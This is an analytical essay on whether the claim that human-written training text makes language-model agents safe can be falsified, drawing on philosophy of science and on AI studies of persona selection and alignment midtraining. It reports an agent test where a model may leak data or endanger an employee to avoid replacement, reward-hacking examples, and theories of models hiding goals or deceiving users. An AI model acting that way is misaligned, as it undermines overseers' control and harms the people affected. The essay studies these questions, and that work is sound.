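# Falsifiability of the claim that human-derived priors make language-model agents safe

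## The claim, its parts, and what it means to falsify it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text, most of it written by people, such as books, news articles, code and forum arguments. Companies turn these models into assistants, which answer questions, and agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running code, searching files or sending messages. The human-prior claim is that learning from human text makes these agents safe, or at least safer than they would otherwise be. Its supporters think an agent behaves tolerably largely because the underlying model picked up human motives and scruples from that text, and only partly because developers rewarded good conduct afterwards.

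The claim matters because developers cannot show a model the correct behaviour for every situation it will meet, so something other than their examples has to determine what it does in the rest. Good behaviour in ordinary use is a fair guide to behaviour under stress if human text determines this in a benign way, but may be no guide at all if something else does. Almost any conduct by an agent, kind or vicious, has some precedent in human writing, so it is not obvious what observation could count against the claim.

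### How developers build an agent

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model sees the opening of a document and adjusts its internal numbers, its parameters, so as to predict what comes next. The product is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author, since predicting a speech or a quarrel takes some working picture of the people in it. (Their wider theory, that later training selects and refines one such character, is among the main arguments for the human-prior claim.)

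In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, or word fragments, of web text. They followed this with midtraining, a shorter stage that used 50 billion tokens of selected data, with longer documents, better sources and some multiple-choice questions. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), midtraining eases the shift from general web text to the specialised material that follows, and seems to help most when the two differ greatly. Some researchers now use it to add documents about how an AI system ought to behave.

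Post-training covers everything after that. Tice and colleagues trained their models to imitate 2.15 million example conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and then to prefer one answer over the other in each of 270,000 pairs. Each model had trained on over a hundred times as many tokens before post-training as it did when imitating these conversations.

Developers of agents usually add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Imitation keeps a model close to existing text, but RL can reinforce actions that no person has ever taken. Marks and colleagues point to networks that learned chess, shogi and Go by RL from random parameters, with no human games to copy, which shows that goal-directed behaviour can arise without a human prior. They also expect that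 very large amounts of post-training would give language models more room to develop such behaviour.

### What a prior decides

In this debate, a prior is the set of behavioural tendencies a model has before later training, and it determines what the model does in situations that the later training doesn't cover. Tice and colleagues use the narrower term "alignment prior" for how likely a base model is to act well or badly when a prompt casts it as a particular character.

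In a very small experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained certain cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These conversations favoured neither explanation. When asked about art, transport and fashion, the first copy consistently preferred the cheaper items. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

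A line of probability shows why. Let $A$ stand for "the assistant values affordability", $U$ for "the assistant values American things" and $D$ for the cheese conversations:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(U \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid U)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(U)}$$

Both values explain the cheese equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds are the same after fine-tuning as before. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning literally works this way, and the formula is best used as a guide to the direction of the effect.

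*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a small amount of contradictory training data can override a prior. The paper uses a fictional trading game in which a model assigns ships to routes. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air was midtrained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter, and another copy on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies were then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same choice of ship. In new cases where the two led to different choices, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. This is the cheese result at a larger scale. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the midtraining, charter-following in the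 first copy fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell from 92% to 46%.

In the formula, each ambiguous example multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds stay the same however many there are. The effects of contradicting examples compound. Even if each one multiplied the odds by 0.97, 164 of them would reduce the odds nearly 150-fold.

### Four versions of the claim

The claim that human text makes agents safe combines several propositions, some of which could be true while others are false. Stating them requires a measurement. In a test that Li and colleagues used, the model works as a company's email agent, learns from its messages that it may be replaced, and can leak company data or endanger an employee to prevent its replacement. The misbehaviour rate is the share of such cases in which the model takes the option that the test counts as misaligned. This rate is $m_H$ for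 the model with the human-derived prior under test and $m_C$ for a control model trained on different data. The safety gap is $m_C - m_H$, so a positive gap supports the human-prior claim.

The *causal* version holds that human text changes the misbehaviour rate, so the gap is not zero. The *directional* version adds that human text lowers the rate compared with other data, so the gap is positive. The *persistent* version holds that the effect survives heavy post-training. The *sufficient* version holds that $m_H$ ends up low enough to call the agent safe, whatever the gap. Anyone asserting the persistent version must give a number for how much post-training counts as heavy, and anyone asserting the sufficient version must give the rate that counts as low enough. The table uses invented rates and sets the safety threshold at 1%.

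| Light post-training: human prior / control | Heavy RL: human prior / control | Refuted | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% | causal, directional, persistent | sufficient |
| 0.8% / 0.2% | 0.8% / 0.2% | directional | causal, persistent, sufficient |
| 0.2% / 6% | 0.9% / 0.9% | persistent | causal, directional, sufficient |
| 8% / 30% | 8% / 30% | sufficient | causal, directional, persistent |

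Two of the other versions depend on the causal version. If the data make no difference, they cannot make a favourable difference or a lasting one. In that first row, the sufficient version holds only in the sense that the agent's score meets the safety threshold. The control meets it too, so something other than the data must explain the safety.

Real results split in the same way. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from the training data, the base model's misbehaviour rate dropped from 45% to 31% on their main set of questions. For human writing about AI, then, the causal version of the claim holds but the directional version fails. Baines and colleagues repeated their trading game on another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and compared imitation with RL. After imitation of ambiguous examples, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% over a control. After RL on the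 task, without written-out reasoning, the increase was 8%, and both models mostly chose profit. The effect of reading the documents was therefore real after imitation but nearly gone after RL. This is weak evidence about the safety of agents in general, because following a trading charter is not the same as being safe.

The choice of control also matters, and the cleanest would be an equally capable language model trained without human text. Game-playing networks that learned from scratch are no substitute, because they cannot read an email. Experimenters therefore vary part of the training text and leave the rest unchanged. The documents that Tice, Li and Baines and their colleagues added were themselves written to order by language models. Such experiments directly test whether training text affects a model's behavior. It takes a further inference to conclude that human text makes a model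 safer than very different training data would, and a defender of the claim can fairly point out that both arms of each comparison included plenty of human text.

### What would count as a refutation

Discussions of falsifiability usually start with Karl Popper, who made refutability the mark of a scientific theory. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper came to think the theory could explain any behavior. It would say that a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save the child both feel inferior, and that the first needs to prove he dares commit a crime and the second that he dares attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would seem to have shifted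 slightly away from it. Nobody would otherwise have expected this, and the eclipse observations of 1919 could have refuted the theory by showing no shift. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, and that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen".

An agent that resorts to blackmail when its job is threatened resembles a cornered employee, and an agent that declines resembles a decent one. Anyone who counts both results as support for the human-prior claim is using one theory to explain opposite behaviors, as Adler did. The four versions of the claim avoid this problem because each rules out some result. The directional version, for instance, would be false if the control misbehaved equally often or less.

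If a hypothesis $H$ and auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together imply an observation, and the observation fails to appear, then at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not show which. The French physicist Duhem illustrated this in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with a case from optics. Franz Neumann had supposed that in polarised light the vibration runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that alternating dark and light bands should then appear under certain conditions, created those conditions, saw no bands, and declared Neumann wrong. But Wiener's prediction also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light, and Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by giving up that assumption. Duhem likened the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose from symptoms of the whole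 body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and examine it.

Testing the human-prior claim requires many other assumptions. Suppose that two models with different pretraining data misbehave equally often. To count this against the claim, one has to assume that the data differed in a respect that matters, that post-training was the same for both, that there were enough test cases to reveal a gap, and that the test measures what the models would do. The last assumption can fail badly. Baines and colleagues questioned two of their charter-trained models in ordinary chat, one trained with the 2% of contradicting examples and one without. Both knew the charter about equally well and professed about the same preference for rules over profit. In the game itself, the model trained with the contradicting examples followed the charter 13% of the time and the other followed it 90% of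 the time, a difference that the chat test alone would not have shown.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, took the argument much further, writing that "Any statement can be held true come what may" if one makes drastic enough changes elsewhere. Philosophers often treat the two positions as one, the Duhem-Quine thesis. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that this misreads Duhem, who denied that an experiment can conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis but did not hold that one can always rescue it. The present dispute requires only Duhem's weaker thesis, which leaves room for cases in which every available rescue is false. Even Quine thought that people naturally prefer the revision that disturbs the rest of their beliefs least. Popper granted that an ad hoc rescue is always possible but said that the theory then loses some or all of its scientific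 standing. Imre Lakatos later tried to say when such a rescue is fair.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo focuses on the test rather than the theory. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis: the hypothesis agrees with the data, and it would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. The second is harder to meet. If the sufficient version of the claim sets its bar at a 1% misbehavior rate, an agent might get through 20 test cases without misbehaving. But an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would do so 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$), so 20 clean cases barely test the claim. With 300 clean cases, the probability drops to about 5%, which begins to look like a severe test, at least for situations like those in the test set.

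### How far a result should move anyone

Few experiments on language models are decisive, so it helps to ask by how much a result should change one's confidence. The standard answer is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a stated rival is true. Multiply the odds on the claim before the result by this ratio and the product is the odds after it. (The odds beforehand are also known as a "prior", but they belong to the researcher and have nothing to do with the model's tendencies.)

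A well-trained assistant politely declining a harmful request might have probability 0.9 under the human-prior claim and 0.8 under the rival claim that safety comes entirely from post-training. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and someone who began at even odds moves from 50% to about 53% confidence in the human-prior claim. If a result instead has probability 0.1 under the human-prior claim and 0.6 under the rival, the ratio is one sixth, and the same person drops from 50% to about 14%. It would take about fifteen independent results of the first kind to offset one of the second. This arithmetic supports Popper's demand for risky predictions, since a result that is likely under both claims cannot change the odds much.

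The opposite outcomes also matter when choosing an experiment. If the first prediction had failed, that result would have had a probability of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the odds of the claim would have halved. A result supporting the claim in the second experiment would have had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, which would have more than doubled the odds. The second experiment is the better one to run for both supporters and critics of the claim.

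Mayo objects to treating such ratios as the whole of the evidence. The ratio takes no account of how hard the researchers searched before they found the result, and it compares the claim only with the rival they named. In her example, a single white swan rules out the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the ratio gives unlimited support to the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white, even though one bird barely tests that figure. Similarly, the evidence might strongly favor the human-prior claim over the idea that pretraining data never matter, yet leave it untested against the idea that they matter only until RL is under way.

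The same calculation can account for Duhem's problem. Suppose the unwelcome result is a safety gap of zero, which a sound experiment again produces with probability 0.1 under the claim and 0.6 under the rival. Suppose also that there is an even chance the set-up is defective, and that a defective set-up shows no gap with probability 0.6 whichever theory is true. The probability of a zero gap is then 0.35 under the claim (half of 0.1 plus half of 0.6) and still 0.6 under the rival. A zero gap would cut the odds on the claim sixfold if the set-up were known to be sound, but here it cuts them by a factor of only 1.7. If a check before the run, such as a task on which everyone agrees the two models should differ, raised confidence in the set-up to 90%, the same result would cut the odds fourfold.

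## The case for the claim and the predictions it makes

The writers whose views are closest to the human-prior claim differ widely on how much human text matters. Some think it gives an agent its understanding of instructions, and others think it gives the agent its norms or its whole character. In the best-known optimistic essay, human text hardly matters.

### Control through training

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published "AI is easy to control" in late 2023. They put the risk that future AI will cause human extinction at about 1%, which Belrose says excludes deliberate misuse. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes the main steps of their argument. Parents and teachers can shape a child only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, but most people still absorb the values of their culture and behave reasonably well. Developers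 have much better access to a neural network. They control all its inputs, can reset it and repeat an experiment exactly, and can adjust every parameter by gradient descent, which calculates the small changes that would improve the network's score. Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would tend to take apart the circuitry behind the plan and put it to better use.

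The introduction to *AI is easy to control* also claims that even an AI too fast for people to supervise directly would be easy to align, meaning easy to give human values. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical reply, quotes this claim.

Human text does not appear in any of these steps. Byrnes objected that the essay implicitly relied on properties of current language models, and asked Pope and Belrose to disavow it in case developers come to train powerful AI in some other way. Belrose replied that the arguments require only "white-box" optimisation, in which developers change the network's parameters directly instead of influencing it through incentives or prompts, and do not depend on artificial general intelligence resembling a language model.

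That reply makes the position hard to test with experiments on pretraining data. If two models with very different data both misbehaved rarely, Belrose could count the result as a success for optimisation. A harmful goal that survived training meant to remove it would count against the position. Byrnes notes that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, but guesses that this is because brains edit desires with a much cruder learning rule than gradient descent.

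### Goals written in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, made a different case in an entry for a 2023 essay contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy. (Pope won a first prize in the contest, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, for an essay against the idea that AI might suddenly diverge from human values as it grows more powerful.) They wrote about language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences in a file.

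The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory, and the program records what the resident observes. The language model rates these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day asking for votes. By evening the whole town is discussing his chances. Anyone can predict such an agent using folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want and believe.

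Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design eases three old problems. The first is that a numerical reward often fails to capture the intended goal. Popov and colleagues wanted a learning agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent that reads "put the red bricks on the blue bricks" would know that flipping does not count. The second is that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests where keys were scarce, and the agents kept hoarding keys when they were plentiful. A language agent would understand that spare keys don't open more chests. The third is that people cannot read a neural network's reasons, but they can read a language agent's file.

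To show what this might be worth, they take the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimates of four probabilities, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. The first is that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4). The others, each assuming the ones before it, are that some systems will meet inputs that lead them to seek power (0.65), that the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity (0.4), and that this will amount to an existential catastrophe (0.95). Their product is the overall risk, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recalculate it with two sets of reductions:

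$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 10\%$$
$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05\%$$
$$0.2 \times 0.49 \times 0.2 \times 0.95 \approx 1.9\%$$

The stated overall reduction is roughly tenfold, but the first recalculation cuts the risk by a factor of 200 and the second by a factor of about five. These figures illustrate the argument and are not measurements.

The argument requires the model to have learned from human text what people mean by "stack the bricks", but not to have picked up any kindness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that the underlying model might have goals of its own. They answer that the model does not know its outputs are steering an agent, and that people could read any plot it stored in the agent's memory. The first answer is weaker now that developers train models to act as agents. The email agent in the test that Li and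 colleagues used also knows its role well enough to find out that it may lose that role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also concede that language agents may do worse than RL agents at tasks that take practice, which would draw investment towards RL, and that not building agents at all may be safer.

### Norms in the text

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues against Pope and Belrose that a model can understand what people want without caring about it. It may easily predict human wishes while caring about something that merely coincides with them in familiar conditions. Pope replied that their argument also covered caring. On this view, human values are easy for a network to learn and easy to connect to its decisions, so networks become aligned as they grow more capable, before any of them could destroy civilisation. A critic replied that the examples in Pope and Belrose's essay were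 about judging acts morally, which is different from caring.

Pope's answer is close to what people now call alignment by default. Human writing is full of norms. Obituaries, complaints about landlords and court judgments all rest on the assumption that some conduct is decent and some is not, so a model that predicts such text well must have learned the difference. On this view, it will then be easier for ordinary training to build on these norms than to build something foreign to them.

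Let $c_v$ be the capability level at which ordinary training reliably ties a network's decisions to human values, and $c_d$ the level at which a network could cause a catastrophe. Pope claims that $c_v < c_d$. This is hard to test safely, because the clearest refutation would be a system above $c_d$ that training had failed to align. Misbehavior in a weaker system proves little, since a defender can say that the system has not yet reached $c_v$. The claim can be tested on current models only if someone states beforehand where $c_v$ lies.

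One version of Pope's view depends on the training data. According to a reader's summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that people develop many general goals, and that text records far more people pursuing complex goals than single-minded people. On this argument, learning systems can follow those examples, so it should be easier to give them a broad set of values than a single obsession. If so, turning a model into a single-minded maximiser should take more training when its pretraining text is rich in ordinary human motives, a prediction that can be tested without a dangerous system.

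### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, give the fullest account of how human text might shape an agent. They credit the idea behind their persona selection model (PSM) to several writers since 2022. PSM builds on a comparison of the language model to an author. In this account, pretraining gives the language model a repertoire of characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction, and real and imaginary AI systems. Pretraining also leaves open what sort of character "the Assistant" is, so the Assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative.

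Post-training then acts as evidence about that character. When developers train the model to give a certain reply, they shift weight toward hypotheses under which the Assistant would reply that way, as in the odds formula for the cheese experiment.

This would explain why narrow training can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states. On this account, the bird names were evidence about what kind of person the Assistant is, which also affects its answers on other subjects. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the odds that the Assistant is a 19th-century writer start at 1 to 1,000, and such a writer is 20 times as likely as a modern one to use an archaic name, three examples multiply the odds by 8,000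 and bring them to 8 to 1.

Training still leaves a range of possible characters, and the conversation can narrow it further. If a user fills a prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, those examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. Under PSM, predicting an agent's behaviour means asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

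Marks and colleagues accept that RL can produce goal-directed networks with no characters in them, so they need a reason to think that post-training a language model has a different result. One possible reason is that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. The evidence they cite for this is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but in a study by Donoway and colleagues, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

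Their other reason is simplicity. A model that can simulate people pursuing all sorts of goals already has general machinery for pursuing goals. Developers mostly reward replies that a helpful, knowledgeable person might give, and adjusting the existing machinery should fit those rewards more easily than building new machinery beside it. Evolution similarly adapted one forelimb skeleton for many purposes in different vertebrates. The analogy is suggestive, but it applies only while the training tasks are of a kind that a person could do.

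Several odd behaviours fit the theory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering a question about why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of an assistant named Pangolin that answers in German, but gave it no German answers to imitate. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This would be unexpected if only demonstrated or rewarded behaviour shaped an assistant. But all these observations came before the 2026 statement of PSM, so they support it less than successful forecasts would.

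PSM makes some predictions. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its operating instructions secret. The developer could train it to say that it doesn't know them, which is a lie, or that it cannot discuss them. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to claim ignorance will produce a persona more willing to lie. An experimenter could train both versions and compare how often each lies about unrelated matters. Equal rates would count against PSM, provided the training worked and the sample was large enough.

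PSM is a theory of human-likeness and does not imply that models are safe, since a faithful simulation of a vindictive person would be vindictive. Marks and colleagues expect any dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and they use the theory to explain why training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious. They also worry that the Assistant will take after the Terminator or HAL 9000, and recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. That advice would be largely unnecessary if they thought existing human text was benign enough. The human-prior claim requires two further assumptions, that post-training settles on a decent character and that this character continues to govern what the agent does under pressure.

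### Evidence from inside the networks

Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity in a network that correspond to concepts. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity down into features, each active on only some kinds of text. If PSM is right, the features active when a model speaks as the Assistant should largely be the ones it uses for characters in ordinary text. This prediction could have failed, because post-training might have built the Assistant from scratch.

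The findings that Marks and colleagues collect mostly favour reuse. An autoencoder trained on a base model typically still works on the post-trained version. Templeton and colleagues found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are strongly active on text where people show those traits. When they injected one of these features into the model's activations, the Assistant began to show the trait. Features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are also often active in conversations with users, so the reused characters are not all human.

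Chen and colleagues found "persona vectors", directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Moving the activity along a vector brings out its trait. Training data, instructions and examples within a conversation can all shift a model along the same vector, as one would expect if training and prompting both give evidence about one character. The vector for evil also breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining text containing those things.

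The most direct evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a network's activity with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful, professional human types. Pushing a model toward the other end seems to make it stop presenting itself as an AI assistant. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can also move it away from the Assistant's end, and it then behaves less like the Assistant. They also found the same axis in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble assistants. Post-training therefore seems to have picked a position in a space that already existed, which is what "selection" means in the theory's name.

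Minder and colleagues found some features that exist only after post-training and so were not reused from pretraining, though these made up less than 1% of the total in that study. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will find a disproportionate number of the features that PSM predicts. Even a system with its own goals that was only playing the Assistant would need a representation of the Assistant, and steering that representation would change how it played the role. The evidence makes it unlikely that post-training built the Assistant from nothing, but it is much weaker support for the claim that nothing besides the Assistant drives the system's behavior.

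### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues are confident that PSM describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will remain a good model. They set out a spectrum of views on how far the language model pursues goals of its own, apart from those of the characters it simulates. These views bear on whether an agent could still surprise researchers who completely understood the Assistant's character.

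At one end, the "operating system" view treats the model as a neutral engine and attributes all goals to the characters it runs. Post-training may add simple machinery, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but no new source of goals. If so, an agent in a strange situation should do what its character would do, and developers could make it safe by ensuring that its character has safe intentions. Training text about characters should also matter a great deal.

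On the "router" view, post-training adds a fairly crude mechanism that chooses which character to run. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The mechanism might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters wants to keep the user engaged. Marks and colleagues also imagine a model that simulates Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system deceives the user although neither character lies. At any moment the agent would behave like some persona, but over time its behaviour would serve a goal that one could probably guess from its post-training. A test of the Assistant's honesty could fail to detect that goal.

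The opposite extreme is the "shoggoth", an alien monster that wears the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the model itself has goals, perhaps incomprehensible ones, and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. It could stop playing the Assistant in extreme situations far from its training. Good behaviour in ordinary tests would then be weak evidence of how the model would behave in the cases that matter most, however much human text it had been trained on.

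There are intermediate possibilities in which something human-like other than the Assistant's own character drives its behavior. Another character may be playing the Assistant and may distort the role for its own ends. Or the model may be generating a story in which a helpful assistant is gradually corrupted, even though nothing in the Assistant's character suggests this would happen. In both cases pretraining text still shapes the outcome, but knowing the Assistant's character is not enough to predict it.

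Marks and colleagues report that when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it produced computer notebook metadata, much as a base model might. If the model had strong goals of its own, as the stronger shoggoth views hold, we might expect it to show them outside conversations too, so this result counts against those views.

Another experiment points the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message that promised a harmless task about dice if a coin landed heads and a request for a plan to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model gave "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across 50 variants, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%. A pure text predictor should have no preference about the coin. Still, a defender of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's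 traits have leaked into the rest of the model's writing, and a defender of the shoggoth view can say that the model itself now has those preferences. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations strongly favour any of the views.

### What each position forbids

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any real person, fictional character or other persona would be evidence against PSM. They add that it is often hard to judge whether a given behaviour qualifies, and they attribute some bizarre errors to a model simulating its character badly. PSM's formal statement also allows for several characters, lapses out of character and new skills, so a single odd transcript will rarely refute it.

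Of these positions, only PSM and the data-based version of Pope's argument clearly imply that the content of pretraining text should affect an agent's motives. PSM therefore implies something like the causal version of the human-prior claim, at least for text about characters and AI systems. It does not imply the directional version, because it leaves open whether human text as a whole makes models better or worse than other data would. The table's middle column reports what proponents wrote, and the right-hand column lists results that their positions appear to rule out, though they did not say so.

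| Position | What its holders wrote | What it forbids, by inference |
|---|---|---|
| Pope and Belrose on control | Gradient descent will make a secret plan to kill less likely. Belrose: this does not depend on AI resembling a language model. | A harmful goal that survives sustained white-box training against it. Equal misbehaviour across pretraining data is allowed. |
| Pope on values | Networks become aligned before they become able to destroy civilisation. | A system capable of catastrophe that ordinary training has failed to align. |
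| Pope on data | Text offers many more examples of people with complex goals than with single-minded ones. | Models that become single-minded equally easily whatever motives their pretraining text contains. |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Language agents pursue the goals people write for them, and people can read their plans. | Agents that understand a written goal but regularly pursue another, or whose actions regularly depart from their written plans. |
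| Marks and colleagues on PSM | Behaviour extremely unlike any persona counts against PSM. Training an assistant to lie about its instructions makes it more willing to lie. | No change in the Assistant when the characters in its training text change substantially. |
| Operating system view | All goals belong to simulated characters. | Sustained pursuit of a goal that no simulated character has. |
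| Router view | Behaviour is persona-like at each moment, and any further goal is predictable from post-training. | An elaborate hidden goal unrelated to anything that post-training rewarded. |
| Shoggoth view | The model has its own goals and could drop the mask in extreme cases. | Very little in ordinary tests, since good behaviour there is what the mask would produce. |

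## The case against the claim, and the view that today's models cannot test it

Byrnes had warned Pope and Belrose that developers might come to train powerful AI in some other way. He has since argued that developers will have to, and that the change will remove whatever safety human text provided. He credits human text with the generally decent behaviour of current language models, so he accepts the causal and directional versions of the human-prior claim for those models. But he rejects the persistent version for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person. J Bostock and Thane Ruthenis, two other writers on AI safety, also distrust extrapolation from current models, for different reasons.

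### Imitation or search

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes starts from the difficulty of the tasks a superintelligence would perform. An AI that builds up a company over years, or works out a new scientific theory, takes a series of actions it would almost never find by chance. Byrnes thinks only two explanations of how it finds them work in practice.

One way for a system to gain abilities is imitation. Developers train it to predict what a skilled person would do in many situations, as in pretraining, and it then does what it predicts. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way, and that since most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless, the models aren't either.

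The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which a system has goals about the future and searches for actions that will achieve them. RL produces such systems, as does model-based planning, in which a program uses a model of the world to predict the results of its options before it acts. Both methods favour whatever scores best, by any available means. According to Byrnes, people who built such agents in the 2010s know from experience that they are ruthless unless programmers go out of their way to prevent it. An agent told that human happiness is good may look for the surest way to produce it, such as drugging people by force. An agent given a rule against lying learns to avoid getting caught instead.

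Byrnes therefore sees two possibilities. In the first, language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and never get far beyond what people have already written, and someone eventually builds ASI by another method that relies on search. In the second, someone finds a way to take language models themselves far beyond human data, which requires the same kind of search and makes them ruthless too. Byrnes expects the first but thinks which one happens hardly matters for safety. His conclusion holds only "by default", meaning without techniques that nobody has yet invented. He grants that human brains also run on RL and planning and that most people are not ruthless, which he attributes to innate social drives. His own research tries to work out how an AI could have something similar.

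Byrnes uses a thought experiment to support the half of the argument about language models, which is the half that most needs support. Millions of models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity was once in much the same position, with no outside source of training data, and it invented language, science and industry. For the models to do likewise, Byrnes thinks they would have to keep changing their own parameters, and something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he expects that errors would build up until the models produced nonsense. They could instead keep whatever led to good results, but that would be consequentialism, and over the centuries it would overwhelm the influence of pretraining. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes said that developers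 could choose "alignment or capabilities, but not both".

A commenter on the essay replied that developers could keep training the model's character throughout. Suppose the model began with $H$ tokens of human text and has since trained on $x$ tokens of new material, a fraction $f$ of which reinforces its original character. The share of all its training data that supports this character is then

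$$\frac{H + fx}{H + x}$$

If $f$ is zero, the share approaches zero as $x$ grows, as Byrnes expects. If $f$ is 0.1, the share never drops below 10%. The formula gives the share of the data, not of the influence, so it cannot show that the character would survive. But it does show that complete dilution depends partly on developers' choices.

Other commenters asked why imitation and consequentialism should be the only options. Byrnes answered that if there were another plausible route to ASI, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is weak evidence about all future methods, especially since Byrnes himself expects the next kind of AI to go from almost unknown to superintelligent within a year or two.

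A better objection from the same exchange is that people also evolved under pressure to seem like good allies, and the result was mostly real kindness, perhaps because faking it is hard work and others tend to notice. If equally capable AI judges checked an agent for deception during training, the same thing might happen. Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent can copy any kind act that training rewards, so training would at best favour real and fake kindness equally. He also doesn't think pretence takes much mental effort, since people easily switch between discussing a television show's plot and discussing its actors. But he was assuming that nobody could read the agent's thoughts.

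### A character nobody has written

Bostock accepts far more of the defenders' theory in *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026). He thinks PSM is roughly true but argues that it will still fail as a safety plan.

The essay compares a language model to a betting market in which each trader follows a rule for predicting text. Pretraining bankrupts the traders who bet on things no person would write. Post-training only moves money among the traders who are already rich. A little post-training therefore has a large effect, provided it selects a kind of character already common in human text.

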